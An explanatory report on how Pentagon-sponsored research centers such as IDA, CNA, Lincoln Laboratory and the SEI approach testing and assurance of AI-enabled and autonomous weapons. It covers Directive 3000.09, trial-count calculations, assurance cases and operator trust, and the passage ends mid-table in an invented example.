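# Defense research centers on military AI: the Institute for Defense Analyses, CNA, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute

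## What are the Pentagon's research centers, and who directs their work on AI?

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization that a university, another nonprofit or sometimes a company runs for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. The United States had 42 in mid-2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). The Department of Energy sponsored 16, including Los Alamos, and the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, sponsored 10. FFRDCs received $15.4 billion in total in fiscal year 2020, about a tenth of federal spending on research and development.

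Four organizations that run defense research centers have published a good deal on military AI: the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), CNA, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). No single office directs that work. Each center's sponsor holds its contract and sets its broad mission, and other offices buy individual studies under the same contract. What the centers know about AI therefore depends heavily on which offices had questions and could pay for studies.

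The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, allows a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) only where neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet a long-term research need as effectively. The main obstacle to using federal staff is that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit specialists. Many of those rules do not bind contractors. Companies, however, have conflicts of interest. A firm that sells drones cannot credibly evaluate a rival's drone, and the rival would not share its design data. An FFRDC gets that data, along with access to government employees and facilities that a normal contract would not give. In exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service, it must operate objectively and independently, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its activities fully to its sponsor,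 and never use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Contracts run for up to five years at a time, and the sponsor can renew them after a review. One Energy Department laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964.

Independence in this sense means independence from vendors, and it protects a center less well against its customer. A center can tell a program office that its missile does not work, but the customer can stop paying, and apart from modest internal research funds the center cannot study what nobody will pay for. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, the current edition of the same congressional report, describes concerns in Congress about weak agency oversight, competition with private firms, "mission creep", contracts awarded without competition, and aging facilities. Joseph Jewell,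 the official who supervises the Pentagon's in-house laboratories, FFRDCs and university-affiliated centers, told DefenseScoop that a review of what the Pentagon owns and sponsors had identified almost 90 distinct entities.

### The four centers

The Pentagon sorts its FFRDCs into three kinds. Study and analysis centers advise on policy, strategy and choices between alternatives. Systems engineering and integration centers help the government specify, buy and connect complicated systems such as satellites. Research and development laboratories invent and prototype technology, then pass it to industry. IDA's main center and CNA are study and analysis centers, while Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI are research and development laboratories. RAND also runs study centers, and MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation run the systems engineering centers.

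| Center | Kind | Origin | Operator | Main defense sponsor | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA, Systems and Analysis Center | Study and analysis | 1956 | IDA, a private nonprofit | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Over 1,000 across all of IDA before the 2025 cuts |
| CNA, Center for Naval Analyses | Study and analysis | 1942 | CNA, a private nonprofit | Department of the Navy | Several hundred |
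| Lincoln Laboratory | Research laboratory | 1951 | MIT | Department of Defense, through an Air Force contract | About 4,000 |
| Software Engineering Institute | Research laboratory | 1984–85 | Carnegie Mellon University | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Several hundred |

IDA, in Alexandria, Virginia, manages three FFRDCs: the Systems and Analysis Center, one for science and technology policy, and one for communications and computing. The Systems and Analysis Center does most of the work relevant to testing military AI. *Institute for Defense Analyses*, a page from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, traces IDA's support for the Pentagon's developmental testing office to a 2009 law that re-established the post of director there. IDA researchers advise on individual programs, develop test methods and help draft guidance that the office issues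 under its own name.

CNA grew out of a group of civilian scientists the Navy assembled during the Second World War to find better ways to hunt German submarines. It still sends analysts to sea with naval commands. Its later work on AI reflects this practice of studying operations as people carry them out, rather than equipment on its own.

Lincoln Laboratory is by far the largest of the four and builds the most hardware. MIT set it up in 1951 to design an air defense network for North America, and sensors, radar and air defense remain central to its work. The Congressional Research Service places its creation in the Second World War, but an earlier MIT organization, the Radiation Laboratory, did the wartime radar work.

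The SEI, in Pittsburgh, began operating in early 1985, when late and faulty software had become a chronic problem for weapons programs. Its best-known product from the early decades is a scheme for rating how mature an organization's software practices are. It also became a center for responding to computer security incidents after a self-spreading program disrupted the internet in 1988. In 2025 the Department of Defense renewed Carnegie Mellon University's contract to run the institute for another five years. The university's *Renewed Mission* describes the SEI as the country's only FFRDC focused on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity.

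### From an office's question to a published report

If the developmental testing office wants to know how many test flights a drone needs before anyone should trust its record at recognizing targets, someone on its staff writes a task description with a budget and a deadline. The sponsor checks that the question falls within the center's core work and is not one a private firm should answer. The department must approve all FFRDC work before it goes on contract, a tighter control than it applies to the similar research centers it funds at universities.

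The center then names a project leader, who collects test logs and contractor data, conducts interviews, and perhaps builds a statistical model. Colleagues outside the project review the draft, as does the office that asked for it. That office can correct facts and dispute interpretations, but the conclusions are supposed to remain the center's own. The product might be a long report, a briefing or a page of recommended language for a manual.

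A marking called a distribution statement determines who may receive a technical document. Statement A allows unlimited public release. Statement B limits distribution to US government agencies, C to those agencies and their contractors, D to the Department of Defense and its contractors, E to the department alone, and F to recipients approved by the controlling office. These markings are separate from classification, so an unclassified report can still be withheld from the public. Government reviewers check the text for security and policy problems before a document receives statement A.

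Reports can be restricted because test results might unfairly help or hurt a manufacturer, or to protect operational details, proprietary data and known vulnerabilities. As a result, frameworks, methods and general surveys come out fairly readily, but the result of a particular test on a particular weapon usually does not. When no public study exists on a question, the centers may have ignored it, or they may have answered it in a document that outsiders cannot get.

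### Machine learning in a weapon, and two kinds of testing

In machine learning, engineers supply many examples, often with labels, and an optimization procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit them, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. For example, a munition that circles an area looking for tanks may use a model that marks each vehicle-like shape in camera frames and gives it a score, such as 0.92 for "tank". Conventional code compares the score with a threshold and passes candidates above it to an operator or directly to the guidance system. Lowering the threshold detects more tanks but also flags more buses by mistake. Because no one wrote rules for what a tank looks like, people can't read the code to learn when the model will go wrong and have to find out largely by testing it.

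A weapon can have either machine learning or autonomy without the other. A program that sorts drone footage for a human analyst is an AI-enabled system, meaning that at least one of its functions depends on AI, but it takes no action itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radars, was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

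Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and then judging whether that is good enough for its use. Developers and program offices run developmental testing while a system is being built, so that they can find faults while they are easy to fix. For the circling munition, they might check how often the recognizer confuses vehicle types in fog. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions, with an enemy who uses camouflage or jams the radio link. Engineers also speak of verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether it serves its users' purpose. A recognizer can meet its specification and still not serve that purpose if the specification never mentioned fog.

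Several Pentagon offices buy this research. The developmental testing office sits under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees operational testing. That office was a major IDA customer until it terminated all of IDA's tasks in 2025, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon formed in 2022, issues guidance on testing AI. The Army, Navy and Air Force pay for studies of the systems they intend to field.

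### Directive 3000.09

Much of the demand for this research comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive governs weapons that can act on their own. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick out and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

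The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but its central rule is that their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an adversary who adapts, and that it will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or seek an operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The AI in these weapons must also comply with the department's 2020 ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

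Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the research under secretary at the first review and the acquisition under secretary at the second. An approved weapon must pass both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and autonomous defenses that protect bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attack are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or any autonomous system that is not a weapon.

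The 2023 edition of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it made the procedure clearer but added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged open reviews, few waivers, and a treaty to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons.

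"Appropriate levels" of human judgment deliberately has no formal definition. US diplomats at the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right amount of judgment changes with the setting. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate over each shot, while a strike in a city leaves more time and demands more care. That is a fair reason to avoid a single number or procedure, but the lack of a definition leaves hard cases open. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The text does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander's original judgment still covers what it hits.

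Public descriptions of the policy often overstate what it requires. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, found no requirement for a "human in the loop" and noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. The 2023 edition kept the looser standard of appropriate judgment.

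In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and required a review every year. The memorandum also called for standardized methods for testing national security AI and for research on "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The deadline fell in early September, but by early December no public report of a new edition had appeared, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

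Congress is considering rules for software the directive largely doesn't cover, including language models, that now helps staff find likely targets before any weapon is involved. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as proposed in May 2026, would make the department set rules on testing, human involvement and approval for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. A Senate committee approved its own provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the Senate text would forbid the military to let AI decide on the use of a nuclear weapon and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also bar the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment",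 again without defining those levels.

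## Why is an autonomous system hard to test?

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected. Testers have well-established ways to gain that confidence for most equipment. For a truck, they measure how far it travels on a tank of fuel, how steep a slope it climbs and how often it breaks down. They don't have to test whether it will stop for a child, because the Army trains and licenses the driver separately. Once software replaces the driver, tests of the truck also have to cover the decisions the driver used to make.

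IDA researchers examined the difficulty of testing autonomous systems in several papers from 2018 and 2019, mostly for the Pentagon's developmental testing office. Tate (2019) says in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that the usual sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests is not enough, because an autonomous system's dependability depends on how its software interprets sensor data, models its surroundings and chooses actions. Some systems also keep changing their own logic after they enter service.

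### Too many situations

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) divides a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and selection. Perception turns sensor signals into objects, such as a person 12 meters ahead. Reasoning draws conclusions about those objects, such as where the person will be in two seconds. Selection picks a course of action, such as braking.

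An autonomous system becomes hard to test when it combines many sensors, maintains an internal model of the world and generates its own options instead of picking from a list. Its behavior then depends on the combination of current inputs, memory, mission and available actions. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that there are too many combinations to test even a representative sample, a problem engineers call the state-space explosion. An anti-lock brake also makes decisions, but it is easy to test because it only compares the reading of one well-understood sensor with a threshold, and engineers can check it across its whole range.

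Testers can't sample the situations a military vehicle will meet the way a pollster samples voters. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them, but only by drawing those thousand at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of these situations or knows how often each will come up. An enemy will also create some of them on purpose, though Sparrow and colleagues consider their distribution unknown even without an enemy.

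Autonomous vehicles with the same design and training may also all fail in the same situation, possibly at the same moment, whereas human drivers make different mistakes on different days. Some machine decisions happen too fast, or too far away, for a person to catch.

### How many trials would be enough?

A small calculation gives a sense of the scale. It is an illustration and does not come from IDA's papers. Suppose testers want to show that an uncrewed truck completes at least 99 percent of its trips without a serious error, and they will accept no failures during the test. If each trip succeeds with probability *R*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. A truck that only just misses the requirement could still pass by luck, with a probability of about *Rⁿ*. Testers who want confidence *C* in the result must make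 that probability no larger than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

With *R* = 0.99 and *C* = 0.90, the answer is 229.1, so the truck must complete 230 trips without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need 388 trips. Stricter requirements raise the number quickly.

| Required success rate per trip | Failure-free trips needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 99% | 230 |
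| 99.9% | 2,302 |
| 99.9999% (one failure in a million) | About 2.3 million |

The last row is realistic. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military fields explosive systems only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million. No one can run enough trials to demonstrate such rates, so the armed forces already rely on arguments based on more than the number of tests.

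Completing 230 trips without a failure supports a conclusion only about trips like those in the test. Suppose that the truck fails once in 1,000 trips in clear weather and once in 10 in fog, and that five of the 230 test trips take place in fog. The truck then has about a 47 percent chance of completing all 230 without a failure. If the Army sends it to a valley where half the trips are foggy, it will fail about once in 20 trips. The testers' calculation would still be correct for the mix of weather in the test.

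Weather is one condition among many. If ten conditions matter, such as light, dust, slope and traffic, and each has three levels, there are 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. At one trip per combination, the 230 trips would cover less than 0.4 percent of them. Running 230 trips for every combination would take about 13.6 million trips. Ten is a low estimate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten weather factors alone, adds terrain, clutter, threats and teammates, and puts the possible combinations in the billions to trillions.

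For ordinary equipment, design of experiments handles this problem well. Testers run a few informative combinations of conditions and fit a model that predicts the results of the others. With ten conditions at three levels each, 27 well-chosen runs can include every pair of levels for any two conditions. This works for a diesel engine, whose power declines gradually as the air gets thinner. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate 2019), a conference briefing, gives two reasons why the method is not enough for autonomy. Testers don't know all the factors that matter, and they can't assume that behavior changes smoothly between the points they test. A recognizer that works at noon and at dusk might fail in midafternoon, when a shadow falls across the road at a certain angle.

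Software updates also make testing harder, because the results of the 230 trips apply only to the version of the software that made them. If the developer retrains the recognizer on more pictures of bicycles, it may get worse at recognizing wheelchairs, and the earlier trips wouldn't show it. Repeating all 230 trips after every monthly update would take 2,760 trips a year. In practice, testers rerun a selection of earlier tests after each change, which engineers call regression testing. Sparrow and colleagues expect this testing to continue for as long as an autonomous system is in use, because its software, its missions and the ways people use it will keep changing.

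A system that learns in the field has no fixed version to test. In an example from the Department of Defense, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, yet it could affect every later mission over brown ground. The vehicle might also gradually lose its original training for rare but important situations.

### Finding out why a machine failed

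If tests can't cover every situation, testers need to learn more from each test. Sparrow and colleagues therefore center their method on diagnosis. When a system does something wrong, engineers should be able to trace the error to its cause and then decide whether they can fix it.

They explain the possible outcomes with a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion. If the radar misses a fast-moving vehicle, something in it is broken, and engineers should be able to repair it without impairing its other functions. Slow vehicles are harder to detect because wind moves trees, and a radar sensitive enough to detect a slow truck will also report some branches. The designers have to choose between false alarms and missed trucks. A stationary vehicle may look the same as the rocks around it, and perhaps no design that fits on the platform can tell them apart. Radar engineers know in advance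 which of these problems they face. Many autonomous systems have no comparable theory, so a program can spend years on a problem that no one can solve.

In 2018, Tesla cars in the company's driver-assistance mode ran into stationary fire trucks at high speed. At such speeds the cars' radar gave many false alarms about stationary objects, so the software ignored these alarms and left the driver to watch for obstacles. Sparrow and colleagues think the software probably worked as its designers intended. If so, testing it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was relying on drivers to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do, which people do badly.

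In the other accident, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Early reports suggested that its sensors had detected her but that it had not tried to avoid her. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before investigators had finished, listed possible explanations. The software might have classified her as a harmless object, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position on the road. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the danger correctly but left the response to the safety driver, because the software raised so many false alarms. Someone watching from outside the car could not tell which of these errors had occurred, and each requires a different repair.

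Telling them apart requires a record of the software's internal state. Engineers call this cognitive instrumentation, by analogy with the gauges that measure temperature and pressure in an engine during a test. The record would include the system's world model, the database of facts about its surroundings that the software consults. A world model can contain errors, or it can be accurate but incomplete. For example, a vehicle that tracks how well its wheels grip may still brake badly on ice if its model does not include temperature.

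Testers can also use the records to find out whether a machine is behaving correctly for a bad reason. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that stops at stop signs because it responds to a certain shade of red, so it would also stop for other red objects. Tate argues that testers should care about reasons as well as results, because good reasons carry over to situations that no one has tested.

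### The ten recurring challenges

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists ten recurring challenges in testing such systems, taken from training materials that the Pentagon was then developing. According to Tate, IDA had identified the challenges, and its analysis became the basis for an online course that the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, opened in September 2019.

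Tate sorted the challenges into four groups and marked which capabilities need new test tools because of each group. The table below condenses his. "Self-organization" means group behavior that arises when machines coordinate among themselves, and "teaming" means work that people and machines share. Tate also names planning as a source of difficulty, but his table has no separate column for it.

| Group | Challenge | Capabilities affected |
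|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Instrumenting machine thinking | Perception, reasoning, deciding, learning, teaming |
| Transparency | Linking system performance to autonomy | All six |
| Transparency | Comparing AI models to reality | Perception, reasoning, learning, teaming |
| Training data | Quality of inputs to machine learning | Learning, teaming |
| Hazards | Elevated safety concerns | Reasoning, deciding, self-organization, teaming |
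| Hazards | Exploitable vulnerabilities | All six |
| Hazards | Emergent behavior | Deciding, learning, self-organization, teaming |
| Hazards | Post-fielding changes | Learning, teaming |
| Human-machine interaction | Concept of operations and training as design features | Teaming |
| Human-machine interaction | Human trust | Teaming |

The transparency challenges begin with the missing internal records described above. Even with good records, it can be hard to connect a single behavior to a mission's success. Haugh and colleagues compare this to working out which player's habits win matches for a soccer team. Testers also need to know whether a world model is good enough. It must hold the right kind of information for the mission, and more detail doesn't guarantee that.

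The training data need testing as well as the system itself. The examples have to resemble what the system will meet in the field, and their labels have to be correct. Rare events are a particular problem because developers who have only a few pictures of an unusual target often show the same ones to the model many times, and it may learn the peculiarities of those pictures instead of the features of the target.

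Testing an autonomous weapon can be hazardous because safety on the test range has always depended partly on an operator's common sense, and the weapon's software probably still has serious bugs. Autonomy also gives an enemy new methods of attack. Haugh and colleagues suggest that someone could repeatedly trigger a drone's collision-avoidance routine by creating illusions of nearby objects. Another difficulty is emergent behavior, which is far from anything the designers intended or expected, and no general theory predicts which inputs will produce it. If a system learns after fielding, testers also have to forecast what it might become, which traditional operational testing never required.

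The concept of operations is the plan for how people will use a system. With ordinary equipment, the services can work out most of the details after engineers finish the design. But an autonomous system's software contains assumptions about when a person will step in and what that person will be watching, so the plan has to be tested while engineers can still change the design. Operator trust also has to be tested, because a team's performance depends on how much its human members rely on the machine.

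Teaming is the only capability that Tate links to all ten challenges. He also asserts, without demonstrating it, that a system that works with people in real time needs a more sophisticated safety argument than a fully autonomous one. This goes against the common assumption that adding a person makes a machine easier to approve, and the Tesla crashes are an example of what he has in mind. The table records expert judgment and doesn't measure how often a problem occurs or how much harm it does, so it works best as a checklist for planning tests.

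### Methods that might help

Haugh and colleagues found researchers working on four main approaches to these problems. One is cognitive instrumentation, which means recording how a system reaches its decisions. But a full record of a neural network's internal numbers is too complicated for anyone to understand, and a short extract may leave out the cause of a fault. If the machine reports its own reasons, engineers still have to check whether the reports are true.

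Formal methods use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property, for example that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is turning. A proof covers every case, which no number of trials can do. But these methods work only on software of limited size and cannot prove some important properties, and any change to the software may invalidate the proof.

Adversarial testing deliberately looks for failures instead of sampling situations evenly. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a program called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to do this. It runs the autonomy software in simulation, fits a statistical model to the results, and finds where a small change in conditions makes a large difference to performance. Testers then concentrate their physical trials there. People who understand the mission have to review the output, because a weakness does not matter if it appears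 only in impossible conditions, such as heavy rain at 40 degrees below zero.

Run-time monitoring adds a simpler program that checks the main software during operations and intervenes when that software is about to do something unacceptable. Much of the case for the system's safety then depends on the monitor, which also needs testing but is easier for engineers to analyze. Monitoring works best for physical limits such as speed or location. Detecting that a system has misread its surroundings is much harder, and an enemy may try to trigger the fail-safe.

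In a second table, Tate matches test methods to the ten challenges, and modeling and simulation is the only method he marks for all ten. This makes sense because a computer can run millions of trips, more than any test range could host. But if every challenge is tested in simulation, an error in the simulator could affect every part of an evaluation, so physical trials are still needed to check it.

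### Building an assurance case

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so IDA proposes combining their results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. Safety engineers developed the idea for complicated equipment that they cannot test exhaustively. The Department of Defense describes a common form in which the team starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The team also records "defeaters", facts that would make a claim false.

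The illustration below, again with invented figures, shows what a case for the uncrewed truck might look like. Its main claim is that the truck can carry supplies without an escort and without hitting anyone, on mapped gravel roads inside a base, in daylight, at no more than 30 kilometers an hour. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The camera software detects people soon enough for the truck to stop | The truck stops within 18 meters on wet gravel; in trials, the software detected people at 25 meters or more | Everyone in the trials wore a bright vest |
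| If the camera software misses someone, a separate laser scanner stops the truck | Trials with the camera switched off; a formal proof that the scanner's stop signal overrides the motor | Something blinds both sensors together |
| The truck stays within the conditions of the claim | Tests of the speed limiter, the map boundary and a light sensor that halts the truck at dusk | Someone reroutes a road after the mapping |
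| Updates do not weaken the other claims | Regression tests before each release | The tests omit the situation that an update made worse |

The claim includes limits on speed, place and light. Because the truck may not operate outside those limits, the team has thousands fewer combinations to test. The team can use the defeaters to decide what to do next. To address the one about the vests, it could repeat some trials with people in camouflage and inspect the internal records to see whether the software responds to the shape of a body or to a bright patch of color.

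With the scanner, the team can use an argument to support a claim that it could not feasibly test directly. Suppose the camera software and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will fail together only once in a million encounters. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 2.3 million trials. Demonstrating one miss in 1,000 takes about 2,300 trials for each device, or about 4,600 altogether. Confidence falls slightly, because a team that is 90 percent confident of each result can be only 80 percent confident that both hold.

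The saving depends on the two devices' misses being unrelated. If a cloud of dust blinds both devices in one encounter out of 1,000, the truck will fail to detect someone about once in 1,000 encounters, a thousand times the rate claimed in the case. The team would have to test both devices in dust, and might then require the truck to stop whenever the air is too dusty, so it would deliver fewer supplies on dry days. Haugh and colleagues expected such trade-offs, in which a program gives up some usefulness to protect against the worst outcomes.

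An enemy could cause the same failure deliberately with a smoke grenade, so the dust problem concerns security as much as safety. Programs usually prepare separate cases for safety, cybersecurity and reliability. Tate admits that he offers no proof, but he argues that a single case for dependability would be easier and more efficient to make, because the same weaknesses cause trouble in all three areas.

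### Can the case become paperwork?

A program manager who is behind schedule has a reason to write the assurance case last. The team would then collect the existing test reports and arrange them to support a decision already made. Reviewers might check that each claim has a document attached without asking whether the argument holds. The most dangerous assumption in the truck's case is that the two devices fail independently. The team makes this assumption when it multiplies the two devices' test results, so it appears in neither set of results and a reviewer could easily miss it.

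Tate anticipates part of this. "A pile of evidence is not an argument," he writes, and he quotes a 2004 software reliability standard from SAE, an engineering standards organization. The standard requires a team to develop its case as it makes design decisions and forbids using the case as a justification after the fact. The case must also include evidence about the software itself, not only proof that the team followed its plan.

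A better reply is that a report of 230 successful trips also depends on assumptions, above all that the field will resemble the test, and these usually go unstated. Once a team has written an assumption down, others can challenge it. The truck's case states that the two sensors are independent, so a critic can point out that dust could impair both.

This reply is sound only if such a critic exists, with access to the data and no stake in the schedule. A standard that describes a good assurance case doesn't supply people to challenge a bad one, and the developer has little reason to look hard for defeaters. The Department of Defense also concedes that assurance cases take a lot of time and money, become difficult to manage for complex systems, and do not readily yield an overall level of confidence. None of IDA's three main papers follows a fielded autonomous system to see whether its assurance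 case held up. Sparrow and colleagues take their precedents from explosives, flight safety and medical devices, where the equipment generally behaves more predictably than a learning system.

### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks

IDA researchers working on operational testing described the problem similarly. In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) wrote that a fundamental challenge is developing trust in a system's decisions across every situation it might encounter. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) then provided a roadmap for assessing whether such systems are effective. By the time the operational test office ended IDA's tasks in 2025, the developmental testing office was issuing its own guidance.

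In February 2025, the Department of Defense published one of its two guidebooks from that year, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It opens with a problem IDA had described in 2018, that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons it gives include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opaque models and dependence on training data. As a result, testers find it hard to generalize from particular tests. The remedies also resemble IDA's. The department wants testers involved from the start of development, recommends formal methods as a supplement to physical trials, and expects test results to shape the plan for how people will use a system.

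The September guidebook on autonomous systems has even more in common with IDA's work. It covers assurance cases, cognitive instrumentation, adversarial testing, formal verification and run-time monitoring. Its list of challenges includes safety, vulnerabilities, data, teaming, opaque components and learning in the field, which all have counterparts among IDA's ten. The list also includes subjects that IDA's did not single out, such as staffing, test infrastructure, ethics and missions that change over time. The Department of Defense says that assurance cases can help with 13 of its 15 challenges, which is a generous estimate because an assurance case organizes evidence but doesn't produce it.

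The similarities between IDA's papers and the guidebooks don't establish that the papers shaped them. The September guidebook's references include a CNA study of how people manipulate performance measures and two IDA documents, a 2024 review of software tools for assurance cases and a 2019 handbook on checking simulations. They include none of the three papers that set out IDA's main analysis and the ten challenges. The ideas were also widespread. Software engineers had been writing about state-space explosion for years, and the guidebook's sample assurance case comes from the safety consultancy Adelard. The clearest documented example of the ten challenges' influence is still the 2019 training course.

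Neither guidebook settles how to test the newest systems. In February the Department of Defense left the testing of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to a later edition. The September guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action, such as software that recommends targets to a human planner. It does discuss fielded systems that keep adjusting to new data, like the vehicle that learned to avoid brown ground. It calls this "recursive self-improvement", a phrase AI researchers more often use for AI that builds more capable AI.

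## How can one tell whether operators trust a machine the right amount?

Operator trust was one of the ten testing challenges that IDA identified, since a crew can misuse a good machine by relying on it too much or too little. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argued that people who discuss "trust" in AI often mean different things. An operator deciding whether to act on a machine's warning needs different evidence from a commander deciding whether to deploy the machine, and the public needs another kind of evidence. Tate also rejected the common advice that engineers should "build in" trust. Engineers can make a watch accurate on their own, but appropriate trust also depends on other people, so design and testing are not enough to produce it.

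Tate calls a system trustworthy if it dependably does its job when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable, and its intended users dependably use it correctly. A car that relies on a bored driver to take over suddenly, as the Teslas did, fails the last condition. Tate also cites a 2015 study of an older generation of mammogram-reading software. Such software had helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinics it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse.

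Evidence that persuades one audience may not persuade another. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This might reassure a nervous passenger, but a regulator learns nothing about the aircraft from it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, and two coauthors proposed in 2020 that testing should build trust among both commanders and operators by giving them clear data. Tate replied that the two groups have separate needs. A commander needs enough justified confidence to authorize the system for a particular use, which an assurance case can supply. An operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which also takes interface design, training and practice.

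More transparency doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for military testers, reviews research in which explanations added to people's workload or lowered their trust in systems that deserved it. In other studies, people trusted the machine simply because it gave an explanation, without examining the explanation itself.

Tate's argument is partly about words, because design plainly affects how people rely on a machine. He says himself that if engineers divide the work badly between person and machine, later changes to the training or the screens generally can't fix it. He is more convincing when he makes the narrower claim that engineers can't guarantee appropriate reliance in advance and often have to learn by trial and error with real users. He supports this claim with examples and reasoning but reports no experiment of his own.

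### Programs that promise trust

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI made "warfighter trust" one of its tenets. According to Mezzacappa (2025), the strategy called for ensuring that trust through education, training and a testing framework with real-time monitoring. This partly answers Tate's objection, because it includes work with the people who will use the systems. But promising to ensure trust is still a mistake when a system performs badly in some conditions, because good training would make operators trust it less there.

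In 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that operators must come to trust the outputs of AI, commanders must come to trust its legal and ethical foundations, and the American people must come to trust the values behind it. She distinguished between these audiences, as Tate recommends, but treated more trust as the goal for each.

The Patriot missile defense system shows the danger of trusting a machine too much. *Developing AI Trust* recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three friendly aircrew. In both cases the operators had the time and the means to see that the target was not a missile and stop the engagement. They did not because they had been trained to trust the system when they should have questioned unusual reports.

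Before the war, the Army had tested Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions during the invasion, many with features that the tests had not included. Several other failures also contributed to the shootdowns, but a program to increase the crews' trust would have made the problem worse.

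### What the right amount means

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches what a system can do in the situation at hand. Averages can easily hide poor calibration. In an invented example, a camera system alerts an operator to 100 possible enemy vehicles, 80 in clear weather and 20 in fog.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
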